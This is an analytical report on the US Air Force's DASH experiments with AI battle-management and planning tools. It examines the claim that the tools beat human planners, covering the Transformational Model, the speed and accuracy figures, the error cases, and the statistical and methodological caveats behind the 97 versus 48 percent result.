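# The Debate over AI Replacing Human Military Planners after the Air Force's DASH Results

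## Military planning and the step the Air Force tried to automate

On January 5, 2026, the US Air Force published Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), which describes an experiment called DASH-3. In the experiment, AI tools and military personnel drafted plans for simulated problems ranging from an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reported that the tools were much faster and that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the people's plans.

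The Breaking Defense headline *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* compares the tools with planners, but in military usage planning and battle management are different kinds of work done at different times. The argument over whether AI could replace planners, staffs or even generals depends a good deal on which kind the tools did.

### What a staff does for a commander

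A military commander has the authority to direct forces towards a mission, and the US services call the use of that authority command and control, or C2. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), the U.S. Air Force's official guidance on the subject, describes the commander's own part as a repeating cycle of understanding the situation, visualising an end-state and a rough way to reach it, deciding, and directing others to act. A staff of officers and enlisted personnel gathers information, advises the commander, and does most of the drafting that turns the commander's guidance into plans and orders.

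The core of that guidance is the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. For example, the intent might be to keep a port open until a convoy has unloaded. Air Force commanders should state what they want and what subordinates must and must not do, then leave the rest to them, so that an officer who loses contact with headquarters can still change the task to suit the purpose. Plans must also serve the intent, so a plan can fail even if it respects every limit of fuel and timing.

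A course of action, or COA, is a proposed way to carry out a military task, specifying which forces do what, where and when. In the planning process that the US services share, the staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, tests each against the enemy's likely responses, compares them and presents them to the commander. The staff writes the full plan or order only after the commander approves one, perhaps with changes. This process can take months for a large campaign.

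Battle management is the minute-to-minute matching of aircraft, weapons, sensors and support to tasks once an operation is under way. The U.S. Air Force classes it as part of executing a plan rather than making one. The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft are doing battle management when they direct fighters in the air. So were the controllers who rerouted more than 600 transport, tanker and medical missions in April 2010, when ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace during a build-up in Afghanistan. Planning continues during execution as conditions change, so the two overlap somewhat. A battle manager who sends a tanker somewhere new has in some sense made a plan, though a small one for immediate use within a larger plan that other people wrote.

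In an attack, battle managers follow a kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. The usual American version has six steps: find, fix (establish the exact position), track, target, engage, and assess. A delay in any of the early steps gives the target time to leave.

### One strike, from task to order

In a hypothetical operation, the commander's intent is to keep a port open. On the second day, a drone spots a mobile missile launcher under some trees inland. The launcher may drive off within the hour, and planners need courses of action for dealing with it.

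The battle managers first have to decide what they can do about the launcher. The Air Force calls this decision "perceive actionable entity." Its *Request for Information (RFI) for Transformational Model* (2025), written for software companies, defines the decision as working out which actions on an object are possible, desirable and permissible, and for how long. The battle managers then state the change they want and the limits on it. In this case, they want the launcher destroyed within fifty minutes, under rules of engagement that forbid a strike while it is next to a clinic.

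The next step, "match effectors", is to identify and rank the units, platforms or weapons that could achieve the effect, according to an Air Force notice on the tenders site BidNet Direct. Here a bomber with long-range missiles might rank first, a pair of fighters second and a ship third.

Planners generate courses of action only at this stage. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) describes a step that starts from the matched effect and weapon, works out what else has to happen for the strike to succeed, and builds "a web of events" that takes every participant through the attack and to a suitable position afterwards. Each path through the web carries an estimate of its usefulness, cost and risks. One path for the bomber might come in from the north over the sea, which avoids most of the radars but needs a tanker. Another might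 come straight from the west, which is quicker but needs jamming aircraft to blind the air defences. Col. John Ohlund, who heads the team behind DASH, similarly told Henley that a bomber may have several avenues of approach, each with its own dangers and its own list of supporting aircraft, reconnaissance and cyber operations.

The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, picks a path. Orders go out to the bomber and its support, the bomber fires, and someone checks whether the launcher was destroyed.

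Under this definition, a tool that generates courses of action starts with a target and a weapon that a person or other software has already chosen. The commander and those handling the earlier steps decide whether the launcher is worth a bomber and whether destroying it will do much to keep the port open. The remaining work is still laborious. In 2024, according to the U.S. Air Force, many people working at once did almost all of it, using software that only presented information.

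### The Transformational Model and its two counts

The names of these steps come from the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage, a map of military decisions that the Air Force developed around 2022. In January 2022, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, assigned a team of officers to find specific, measurable improvements to command and control. Brig. Gen. Daniel Clayton, who later led the team, recalled in the Mitchell Institute's *Fireside Chat* (2024) that the official dictionary defined both "command" and "control", but that practice differed vastly between the services. Officials also complained in FedScoop's *Air Force develops new model for battle management to underpin requirements* that software companies were demonstrating products based on a flawed or outdated understanding of the work, which could lead commanders to make bad decisions faster.

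Clayton's team is the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) Cross-Functional Team. ABMS began as something like a successor to the J-STARS radar aircraft, then became a series of experiments in connecting sensors and weapons, and later a formal programme. Brig. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the acquisition side, told the Mitchell Institute audience that the label had come to mean "at least five different things". Officials kept the label for the budget and named the wider system the Department of the Air Force (DAF) Battle Network. In AFCEA's *Illuminating the Department of the Air Force Battle Network*, Cropsey described that network as everything that has to work together for command and control: sensors, fighters and satellites, the communications between them, and the computing that turns their data into information a person can use to make decisions. The network is also the Air Force's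 contribution to a larger Pentagon plan to connect all the services and their allies.

Col. Jonathan Zall, who developed the model, borrowed the method from systems engineering. It divides a complicated activity into functions, and those into subfunctions, until each one is a single kind of choice with a known list of the information it requires. The result should hold for any aircraft, headquarters or decade. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* reports 52 subfunctions in four areas: battle command, battle planning, battle analysis and battle management. In *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, Zall told Brown that such a list separates the tasks that suit "machine teammates" from those that need a person. The Air Force can then use each subfunction as the specification for one small program, which it calls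 a microservice, and compare a crew that has the program with one that doesn't.

Breaking Defense described course-of-action generation as one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. That count is correct but covers only battle management, while the total of 52 also includes planning, command and analysis. Planning had 12 entries when Clayton described it in 2024. If that figure still holds, command and analysis share the other 27. The domains have changed slightly over time. The C2 models in the U.S. Air Force's *Request for Information (RFI) Transformational Model* (2023) covered command, plan and battle management, but not analysis.

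Some of the 13 battle-management functions follow one another, as in the strike on the launcher, but together they are not a sequence of steps that produces a plan. Officials told FedScoop that the functions also include parsing orders and plans, facilitating coordination, and improving situational understanding. A plan must exist before it can be parsed, and the other two functions continue throughout an operation. The DASH-3 tools therefore performed one of the 13 battle-management functions, or one of 52 functions across the whole model, and none of the dozen that the Air Force classifies as planning. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund called generating courses of action "just one small portion of the larger apparatus". Neither fraction measures a share of the work, because the functions may differ in difficulty and in how much depends on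 them. Companies could also write software for the other functions.

It is less certain that command really divides into these subfunctions. Zall told Brown that calling battle management an art tends to end a conversation to which science could contribute, though he granted that there is no "mathematical solution for war". He calls the model a theory, and he admitted to DefenseScoop that he was not sure it had completely transformed the Air Force's modernisation efforts yet. An experiment on one subfunction can show that software speeds it up, but it is much weaker evidence that a sound decision is the sum of such parts, because the parts can compete for the same resources. The northern route for the bomber may look excellent on its own but use the tanker that another strike needs.

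### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

The DASH tools are decision-support systems, meaning software that informs or recommends but does not release a weapon. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A drone that circles an area, picks out a radar by itself and dives on it fits that definition, while a program that proposes sending a bomber against the same radar does not. The Pentagon's requirement of human judgement over the use of force appears in a directive about weapon systems, not planning software.

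In its broad sense, decision support includes both tools that sharpen a commander's awareness of the situation and tools that suggest courses of action, as long as a person releases the weapon. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) separates the two because suggestions reshape the choice itself. Its examples of the second kind include Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that aims to use large language models to draft operations plans and wargame courses of action. The U.S. Air Force drew a similar line in its 2025 notice, but used "decision support" to mean only the exchange and display of information. The service wanted software that would go further and assist with battle-management decisions or automate them.

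Two phrases about the person's role cause more confusion, and Ohlund defined them for SIGNAL Media. With a human *in* the loop, a person helps form the decision. With a human *on* the loop, the computer makes all the recommendations and does the triage, prioritising and sequencing, and the person will "just make some final decisions". In the launcher example, a battle manager in the loop might sketch the northern route, have the software check the fuel and timing, dislike the answer and try again from the west. A battle manager on the loop would receive three complete packages, ranked by preference, and choose one.

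Writers on autonomous weapons usually define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently from Ohlund. In their usage, a human in the loop must approve each attack before it happens, while a human on the loop supervises a system that will attack by itself unless the person stops it. If nobody can step in, the human is out of the loop. An officer who approves every strike from a list that software has drawn up and ranked is on the loop in Ohlund's sense but in the loop in theirs.

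Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, who commands the unit that hosts the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". Under Ohlund's definitions, that promise holds whether the human is in the loop or on the loop. It covers who approves a strike, but not how much of the plan that person has thought through.

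## What the DASH experiments tested and found

DASH stands for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Air Force ran three of these experiments in 2025, each on a single function from the Transformational Model. Their order matched the steps battle managers would take to deal with the launcher under the trees. DASH-1 covered deciding what to do about a target, DASH-2 covered choosing a weapon, and DASH-3 covered planning the attack.

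The experiments all followed much the same format. For about two weeks, teams of programmers built software in an unclassified building in Las Vegas while air battle managers tested it and pointed out problems. The battle managers also worked through simulated combat without the software, which gave the Air Force a baseline. Most of the published numbers come from press releases and interviews with the officers in charge. The numbers sometimes differ, partly because the officers were not always measuring the same thing.

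### DASH-1: deciding what to do about a target

The first sprint, in April 2025, dealt with "perceive actionable entity", the decision about what to do with an object, such as an enemy launcher to strike, a crew to rescue or a friendly unit to resupply. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that four company teams and one team of Air Force programmers worked with American and Canadian battle managers. Their software had to produce "battle effects", which are recommendations that respect limits such as the rules of engagement and the time available. The Air Force let the programmers choose the format and the interface.

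The battle managers first ran a combat scenario with only their existing tools and training, then ran a similar one with the new software. Changing the scenario stopped them from reusing remembered answers. But they had already practiced on the first scenario when they used the software, which may explain some of the improvement. Experimenters usually control for this by having half the crews start with the software, but that was hardly possible while the programmers were still writing it.

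Col. Christopher Cannon, who then led the ABMS team, told Henley that people working with the software made decisions seven times as fast on average. The software also responded to more than twice as many "dilemmas" as people did alone, and it generated three times as many valid solutions. Its errors were "on par with human error", which Cannon thought was not bad for a week of coding.

Only the sevenfold figure describes people using the software. The others compare the software's own output with that of people working alone. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported the doubling as an increase in the dilemmas that people could address with the tools' help, but Cannon had credited it to the software.

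The software produced three times as many valid solutions as the crews at the same error rate because it proposed three times as many actions, so it also produced three times as many invalid ones. Cannon gave no percentages, but if, for example, a crew proposed ten actions, of which eight were valid and two were not, software with the same error rate would propose thirty, of which twenty-four were valid and six were not.

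Raft, a defence software firm, advertised that at a DASH sprint its tool had a 99 percent success rate in "identifying and responding to hostile formations", in under two seconds. The sprint was probably DASH-1, since the tool also produced battle effects. The figure can't replace the missing Air Force numbers, because it is the company's own claim and responding to a formation isn't the same as recommending a good response.

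### DASH-2: matching weapons to targets

DASH-2, held in July 2025, covered the next step, "match effectors". Six companies and one Air Force team built tools for it. The scenario was a generic fight between red and blue sides, in which blue aircraft crossed into red territory, bombed or shot down their targets and left. A DefenseScoop reporter watched part of the sprint for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The teams tested their code in 45-minute simulations. When a task arrived, the software returned a ranked list of weapons and platforms, often with reasons for the ranking, and the battle manager chose from the list. The programmers often sat beside the battle managers and changed the code in response to their complaints.

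Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, explained to DefenseScoop why matching takes people so long. A difficult target might need one weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link between them, all free at the same time. The simulation also included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities, which Air Force crews seldom direct. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger said that when he needs sensors on something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. For someone in his position, seeing options he would not have considered may be as useful as saving time.

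The software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

A better-known figure comes from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the ABMS team, who spoke to reporters at a conference in September 2025. Gen. Claude said that the software generated 10 courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while people generated three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned this into a 400-fold difference in speed, as follows:

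- The software's rate was 10 plans in 8 seconds, or 1.25 plans per second.
- The people's rate was 3 plans in 960 seconds, or one plan every 320 seconds.
- In the 320 seconds that people needed for one plan, the software could produce 1.25 × 320 = 400.

The arithmetic is right, but it measures plans per second, and a commander whose target launcher is about to drive away may care more about how soon there is a set of options to choose from. The software produced its set 120 times faster (8 seconds against 960). The ratio rises to 400 because the software produced ten plans and the people produced three. This calculation counts every plan, whether or not it would work, and leaves out the time somebody needs to check them. Even if only seven of the software's plans were viable and all three of the people's were, the ratio would still be 280.

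The experiments tested the software's choice of weapons, so "plans" also overstates what it produced. Gen. Claude referred to courses of action, and Breaking Defense referred to battle plans, but in the Air Force's model, the route, tankers and jamming are planned after the weapons are chosen.

Col. John Ohlund, the head of the DASH team, gave DefenseScoop a much lower figure than 400 for the same sprint, saying that the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster". Senior Airman Besner Carranza, who took part, said the process had taken his crew about 10 minutes without the software, whereas Gen. Claude's figure was 16 minutes. Ohlund may have averaged over all the tools or included the time people spent choosing from the list, but he didn't explain. The counts of options don't match either, since 30 times more is a far bigger gap than 10 against three. If the 30-fold figure refers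 to the tools that produced 6,000 solutions, people must have produced about 200 in the hour, while a crew working at Gen. Claude's pace would have produced 11. The two officers were probably counting different things. All of the figures put the software well ahead.

### Two accounts of DASH-2's accuracy

Air Force officials also described the quality of the DASH-2 recommendations in two rather different ways. The official release described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance", and Ohlund called its error rates "commensurate with human error". But Ohlund also said that about 70 percent of the recommendations battle managers received from one company's tool were valid, and he estimated that a single fix to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

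Gen. Claude was less enthusiastic a few days later. He told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that the software's courses of action "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor, which the software recommended without accounting for cloudy weather. Such a weapon finds its target by heat, which thick cloud can hide. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reported the same example. This kind of recommendation looks sensible because the weapon exists, the aircraft can carry it and the target is within range, so only someone who knows both the sensor and the forecast would spot the error.

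Mohan also mentioned cruder failures. The tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a particular message, which suggested to him that the Air Force could organise its data better. The companies also had trouble combining the various sources into one common data set. Gen. Claude mostly blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in "all the checks and balances", and he expected later versions to account for such factors.

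The two accounts are compatible because the release compared the software with people, while Gen. Claude compared it with the standard a plan must meet before anyone flies it. Software that makes as many mistakes as a tired crew on an unfamiliar problem is on par with human performance, but many of its plans may still fail. Whether parity was an achievement depends on how often the people in DASH-2 were right, which neither the release nor the officers' interviews report. The reports also don't show whether accuracy fell after DASH-1, since Cannon had claimed only parity for that experiment too.

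### DASH-3: drafting courses of action

The September 2025 sprint moved on to the function "generate battle courses of action". The Air Force had tried this before. Brown reported a sprint in September 2024 at which airmen and companies used the Transformational Model to generate courses of action, but gave no results. In DASH-3, six companies and one Air Force team built the tools. The people came from the US, Canadian and British forces, and Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that they included officers and enlisted personnel, some junior and some senior, whom the organisers rotated through the experiment. (SIGNAL Media dates the sprint to December, but an Air Force photograph shows Ohlund briefing the participants on September 24.)

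Breaking Defense reported four kinds of problem. Planning an airstrike and rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base were familiar Air Force work. The other two were gathering intelligence on an odd electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The ship problem shows why this function is harder than choosing a weapon. A workable plan might need fighters overhead, a tanker to refuel them, something to jam an approaching missile, and a way to get each into place before the enemy arrives. If the tanker is twenty minutes late, the rest of the plan may fail.

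The people had an hour to solve the problems. They and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets showing each missile's and jammer's chance of defeating a given target. Ohlund has since given several reasons why these conditions were harder on the people than on the software.

The tools drafted courses of action in under a minute, taking into account risk, fuel, time limits, routes and which aircraft should fly together. People typically took around 19 minutes. Of the best tool's courses of action, 97 percent were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the people's.

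For the first two sprints, the Air Force claimed that software was much faster than people and made errors about as often. In this sprint it claimed that one tool was also much more accurate, and for the first time it published accuracy percentages for both the tool and people. The 97 percent figure applies only to the best of the seven tools. Henley gave no figure for the other six and did not report how many plans the Air Force scored or by what rules.

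Ohlund's two figures for speed don't quite match. Ohlund said the tools were "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods, which would cut 19 minutes to nearly two. But Ohlund also said the tools took less than one minute, a saving of about 95 percent or more. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because "up to" should make 90 percent the most that any tool saved. Ohlund may have compared the tools with a different baseline, or included some human work in one of the two figures. The difference matters little, since a staff that gets its draft in two minutes instead of 19 saves nearly as much time as one that gets it in one.

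First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who serves in an airborne air control squadron and used the tools, arrived sceptical and came to trust them more. She described some of their outputs as "about 80% solutions" that "weren't perfect" but gave her a good foundation. An 80 percent solution is a common military expression for a plan that is mostly right and needs more work, so her figure can't be compared directly with the 97 percent. She was also talking about the tools in general, and may have had one of the weaker ones in mind. Still, an experienced officer may want to change a good deal of a plan that passes a test of viability. The Air Force scored viability but hasn't published a measure of how much work the drafts needed, such as how long people spent improving them.

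### Hallucinations and the weather

Ohlund also said that his team "didn't observe hallucinations" in DASH-3. A hallucination usually means something a language model has made up, such as a squadron that doesn't exist. The companies had designed their tools to avoid this, and the organisers watched the outputs for it. Supplying the software with a fixed set of documents probably helped too, since a tool that draws its missile ranges from a spreadsheet is less likely to invent them. Ohlund remained wary of language models that haven't been trained on military jargon and acronyms.

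Ohlund's finding of no hallucinations presumably means only that the tools invented nothing. Henley described hallucinations more broadly, as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. By that definition even the best tool must have produced some, because 3 percent of its plans were not viable. The War Zone's headline also applied the term to errors like the one with the infrared weapon in DASH-2. That weapon was real and the software described it correctly, but did not account for the clouds. A tool could make that mistake repeatedly without hallucinating in Ohlund's sense.

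Two of the officers in charge gave different impressions of whether DASH-3 tested for that mistake again. Lt. Col. Shawn Finney told SIGNAL Media that weather data was a key focus of the sprint. Ohlund told Henley that weather "wasn't a primary focus" and that the Air Force intended to add weather data to later models. Henley's description of the method supports Ohlund's account. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers used "white carding", in which a person interrupts the exercise to announce an event such as a closed airfield or a delay.

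That helps explain why Finney described weather as a dilemma for the crew to discuss and work around. A card saying that an airfield has closed creates such a dilemma. It tests whether a plan can survive the loss of a runway, but not whether the software will detect cloud over the target in a forecast and reject a heat-seeking weapon without being told to.

The 97 percent score and the absence of hallucinations don't show that the companies have fixed the infrared error. That error belongs to the matching step, which DASH-2 tested. In the Air Force's model, this step ends before a course-of-action tool starts work, so a DASH-3 tool could have scored 97 percent without ever choosing between an infrared weapon and a radar-guided one. It did have to choose supporting aircraft and sensors, some of which also depend on the weather, so DASH-3 may have tested something similar. But the published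 accounts don't show that anyone repeated the DASH-2 problem and got a better answer.

### The 2026 sprints

In May 2026, the Air Force started to combine the three functions from the 2025 sprints at a two-week event called MASH (Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The event used the functions in sequence, with a separate tool for each. Henley reported in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that six companies and one military team took part again. Space Force members worked alongside the Air Force crews for the first time.

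The three tools in each simulation came from different companies. To make them work together, the Air Force Research Laboratory built an "orchestrator", software that passes data between the tools in a form they can all use. The battle managers saw the same interface whichever company's product was running behind it. Because the government owns the orchestrator, it can in principle replace one company's weapon-matching tool with a better one without changing the others.

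When the tools are joined, one tool's mistakes can carry into the next, a risk that the 2025 sprints could not measure. The tool that drafts courses of action uses the matching tool's choices, so a heat-seeking weapon chosen for a cloudy day can spoil an otherwise excellent plan. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be right together only about 73 percent of the time, or about 91 percent if each is right 97 percent of the time. The real rates could be higher, because battle managers might catch some mistakes between steps and a later tool might reject a bad match. MASH was a good opportunity to measure this, but in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said only that data analysis was ongoing and that early trends showed a significant acceleration in decision-making.

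Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but could do five or six in that time with the software, or about one every ten minutes. This is one officer's estimate, and his team had also had a week's practice. But it may be a better guide to what a headquarters would gain than the 400-fold figure, because it includes the time people take to read the software's output and decide.

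Another sprint followed in July. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes the sprint's task as automating recommendations for action against targets and rapidly generating courses of action, roughly the functions in DASH-1 and DASH-3. A member of the Space Force led the crew. The rules of engagement changed during the simulation, so a plan that was permissible when the software drafted it might not be a few minutes later.

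The Air Force announced the results on September 8 (Edwards, 2026, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). The laboratory had software that assessed each run as it happened, both with and without the companies' tools, so measurements exist. Yet *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) contains no figures for speed or accuracy, and neither release updates the accuracy figures from DASH-3. The main finding in Henley's release was that Air Force and Space Force crews faced the same mental demands, and that a well-designed tool could relieve some of them. SIGNAL Media had reported plans for three events in 2026, and MASH and the July sprint account for two.

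Ohlund said that the July experiment "focused on game theory", the study of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. Henley did not describe how the teams applied it. Ohlund also said that the Air Force was moving from simple, reactive scenarios to ambiguous ones, in which crews must act first, weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer". Such problems are closer to war than a drifting ship with a list of available aircraft, but they are harder to score. A scorer can check fuel and timing to see whether the bomber's northern route is possible, but whether it is a good idea may depend on whether the enemy expects it.

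## Whether the results show that AI plans better than people

The DASH-3 scores, 97 percent against 48, suggest that AI plans better than people. That conclusion holds only if four other things are true:

1. The people in the experiment were as good at planning as the people who would do it in a war.
2. They worked on the kind of problem, and with the kind of data, that they would have in a war.
3. The score measured how good the plans were.
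4. The tool that scored 97 percent was typical of AI planning tools.

Soon after the scores came out, Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several caveats about the participants, the data and the winning tool. Other Air Force documents give reason to question what the score measured.

### Who the people were

Ohlund said the organisers deliberately pushed the participants "outside of their comfort zone". Most had trained for air operations, and they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and jammers. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, the use of radio and radar signals to jam or deceive an enemy. That airman had to protect a drifting ship from missiles using a spreadsheet to learn what a naval specialist already knows, but could usually have asked such a specialist in a headquarters.

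Some of the participants were more senior. The Air Force hasn't said how many, or whether they did better, and the average could hide a large difference. Suppose, to invent some figures, that experienced officers wrote a third of the plans and 84 percent of theirs passed, compared with 30 percent of the juniors'. The average would be 48 percent, which is 49 points below the best tool, but the experienced officers would be only 13 points below it.

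The officers in charge also think that crews should be able to handle such problems. Col. Jonathan Zall told DefenseScoop that the problems "don't respect the boundaries of our services". Speaking about the 2026 experiments, Ohlund similarly told Henley that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation but should still prepare the options for the general who does. If the officers are right, the participants were a fair sample of the people who will get this work, and their low score is a good reason to help them. Software is one way to do that, but longer training or a naval officer in the room might also work, and DASH-3 didn't test either.

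### Unfamiliar data and deliberate stress

The crews normally use classified networks with real data on how weapons perform. Getting security approval for new software on those networks can take months, so the organisers used unclassified approximations. This let six companies take part, but the crews had to work without the systems and figures they knew.

Experience may even have lowered the human planners' scores. A battle manager who used a missile's real range from memory could write a plan that would work in a war but fail under the experiment's substitute figures, and it would be scored as bad planning. Nobody has reported that this happened.

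The organisers also deliberately put the crews under stress, which did not affect the software. Ohlund wanted a realistic environment in which people had to produce a plan at once, and he described the pressure as "go go go".

A fairly good reply to all this is that the software was new to the material too, and had never attended a staff college or worked in an operations centre. Both sides received the same 20 or so pages. People forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure, while the best tools retained everything. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. War is stressful and unfamiliar, and an attack that cut a headquarters off from its specialists could leave a small crew in much the same position as the one in Las Vegas, so a tool that performs better in those conditions offers a real military advantage.

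But if forgetting was the main problem, a simpler tool than an AI planner might have fixed much of it. The published accounts don't say whether the participants could look things up during the hour. If they couldn't, the experiment partly tested their memory, and a searchable table of missile ranges might have raised their score considerably.

Planners in a war would also face a different kind of unfamiliarity than the crews did in DASH-3. Much of what was new to the crews was written in the briefing, so a tool that absorbed the briefing perfectly had most of what it needed. In a war, the enemy may have a jammer that no one has recorded, or may have left the launcher under the trees as a decoy. People might handle such surprises badly too, but DASH-3 does little to show whether people or AI would handle them worse, because both worked from the same documents.

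### What counted as a good plan

The Air Force hasn't published a definition of "viable and tactically valid". The closest thing to one is in JBSA News' *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* (2024), where Col. Cannon said of the September 2024 sprint on the same function that the software should not ignore good options that were "physically possible and tactically sound". If the DASH-3 phrase means about the same, the score is the share of plans that met a minimum standard. In the launcher example, the bomber's northern route might meet that standard with little danger to anyone, and the western route might meet it while putting two more aircraft at risk. Both plans would count equally, so a tool that always chose the worse one could score 100 percent.

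The organisers had intended to measure more than this. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to DASH-3, lists questions for the sprint to answer, including how many opportunities for a decision the human-machine team recognised or missed, how fast and accurate its decisions were, and how confident the human operator was in the solution. The laboratory planned to judge the software on speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. In 2024, Cannon had described completeness as whether the machine considered every available asset and choice. In its notice for that earlier sprint, the U.S. Air Force also asked whether anyone could measure the usefulness, cost and risk of a course of action.

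The 97 percent measures only correctness. In principle, a tool could get that score by answering the easy problems and skipping the rest, while a crew that attempted everything got 48 percent. There is no sign that the best tool did this, and Breaking Defense reported that the tool produced more courses of action than the people did. A count of missed opportunities would settle whether it skipped harder problems.

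Viability is still worth measuring, because a plan that can't work is useless. About half of the people's plans weren't viable. How much that matters depends partly on how many plans a crew produces, since a commander needs only one that works. If a crew drafts three plans, each with a 48 percent chance of being viable, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86 percent. Someone then has to identify a viable plan, which is much harder when half the drafts aren't. A staff would normally do this by testing each draft against the enemy's likely responses, but the accounts of DASH-3 don't mention such a step.

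### How the best tool got its score

The company that made the best tool had first done a lot of work on the briefing. Ohlund said it "had normalized all the data", adjusted every spreadsheet and "translated all the narratives". Normalising data means putting it into a consistent form, such as giving every missile's range in kilometres rather than some in nautical miles. Translating the narratives presumably meant turning prose, such as the commander's intent, into something the program could use.

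This makes it harder to describe the result as a machine beating people. Working out what the commander wants is a large part of a planner's job. If the company's staff did some of that work in advance, the 97 percent score reflects the work of both the software and the people who prepared the material it read. The crews had to interpret the same pages themselves and remember the contents.

Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that his team also held several "academic sessions" to teach the companies about the Transformational Model, its requirements and the outputs the organisers expected. In DASH-2, some companies ran through the simulation while airmen explained the problem to them, and Capt. Steven Mohan told DefenseScoop that the battle managers had in effect taught them to speak the crews' language. The tools were therefore built with a good deal of advice from the profession they were competing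 against. A fairer contest would also give the crews the cleaned-up tables and the same lessons on what a good answer looks like.

It is also unclear how typical the best tool was. Ohlund's 97 percent is for the best of the seven tools, and the other six might have scored in the nineties or done worse than the people. The 48 percent apparently covers all the people together. If seven crews had invented scores of 20, 30, 40, 45, 51, 65 and 85 percent, they would average 48, but comparing the best tool with the best crew would give 97 against 85.

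A defender of the comparison could answer that an air force can buy the best program and copy it to every headquarters, which it can't do with its best crew. The best score may therefore be more useful to a buyer than the average. This assumes that the tool would still be the best on new problems and that its makers would be available to prepare the data again. The best score also describes only one product, so anyone claiming that AI in general plans better than people would need to know how the other six did.

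### Whether chance could explain the gap

The gap between the people's results and the tool's is probably not a fluke of small numbers, although the Air Force hasn't said how many plans it scored. If 12 of the people's 25 plans passed and 32 of the tool's 33, the results would match the published percentages, though these counts are invented. The 95 percent confidence intervals, a standard allowance for luck in a sample, would then be about 30 to 67 percent for the people and about 85 to 99 percent for the tool, so they wouldn't come close to overlapping.

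Pooling the plans would give 58, of which 14 failed. If the source of a plan made no difference, the failures would be spread at random among the 58, and the tool would have one or none of them only about once in 58,000 tries.

The real samples can't have been much smaller than this. If both percentages are simple counts of plans, rounded to the nearest whole number, the tool must have produced at least 29 plans, because 27 successes out of 28 would round to 96 percent. By the same reasoning, the people must have produced at least 21. Even with samples that small, the probability of such a large difference arising by chance is about one in 11,500.

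These calculations understate the uncertainty, perhaps by a lot, because they treat every plan as a separate test. If 25 plans came from five crews, and two of the crews misread the same spreadsheet, many of the failures would have a single cause. There were also only four reported kinds of problem, so a crew that didn't understand jamming might have failed on one kind repeatedly.

Picking the best of seven tools also adds some luck to the result. If all seven had a true pass rate of 90 percent and drafted 33 plans each, at least one would score 97 percent or better about two times in three. The winner's score may therefore overstate its true pass rate by several points, but this kind of luck can't raise a tool's score from 48 percent to 97 percent.

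The gap in scores is very likely real for the people, tools and problems tested. Whether it would be as wide elsewhere depends on how the organisers chose and prepared the two sides, and a larger sample of the same kind would not resolve that.

### The time before the clock started

The speed comparison has a similar weakness, because the published times, under a minute for the AI tools and about 19 minutes for people, leave out programmers' earlier work on the tools. A photo caption in the 505th Command and Control Wing's *Human-Machine Teaming boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes DASH-3 as a two-week sprint. The companies also had access to the laboratory's task description from July 11, about two months before the sprint began.

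One could count the two weeks against the time the tool saves. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, or 4,800 minutes, so a tool that saves 18 minutes per problem would have to solve about 267 problems to make up for them.

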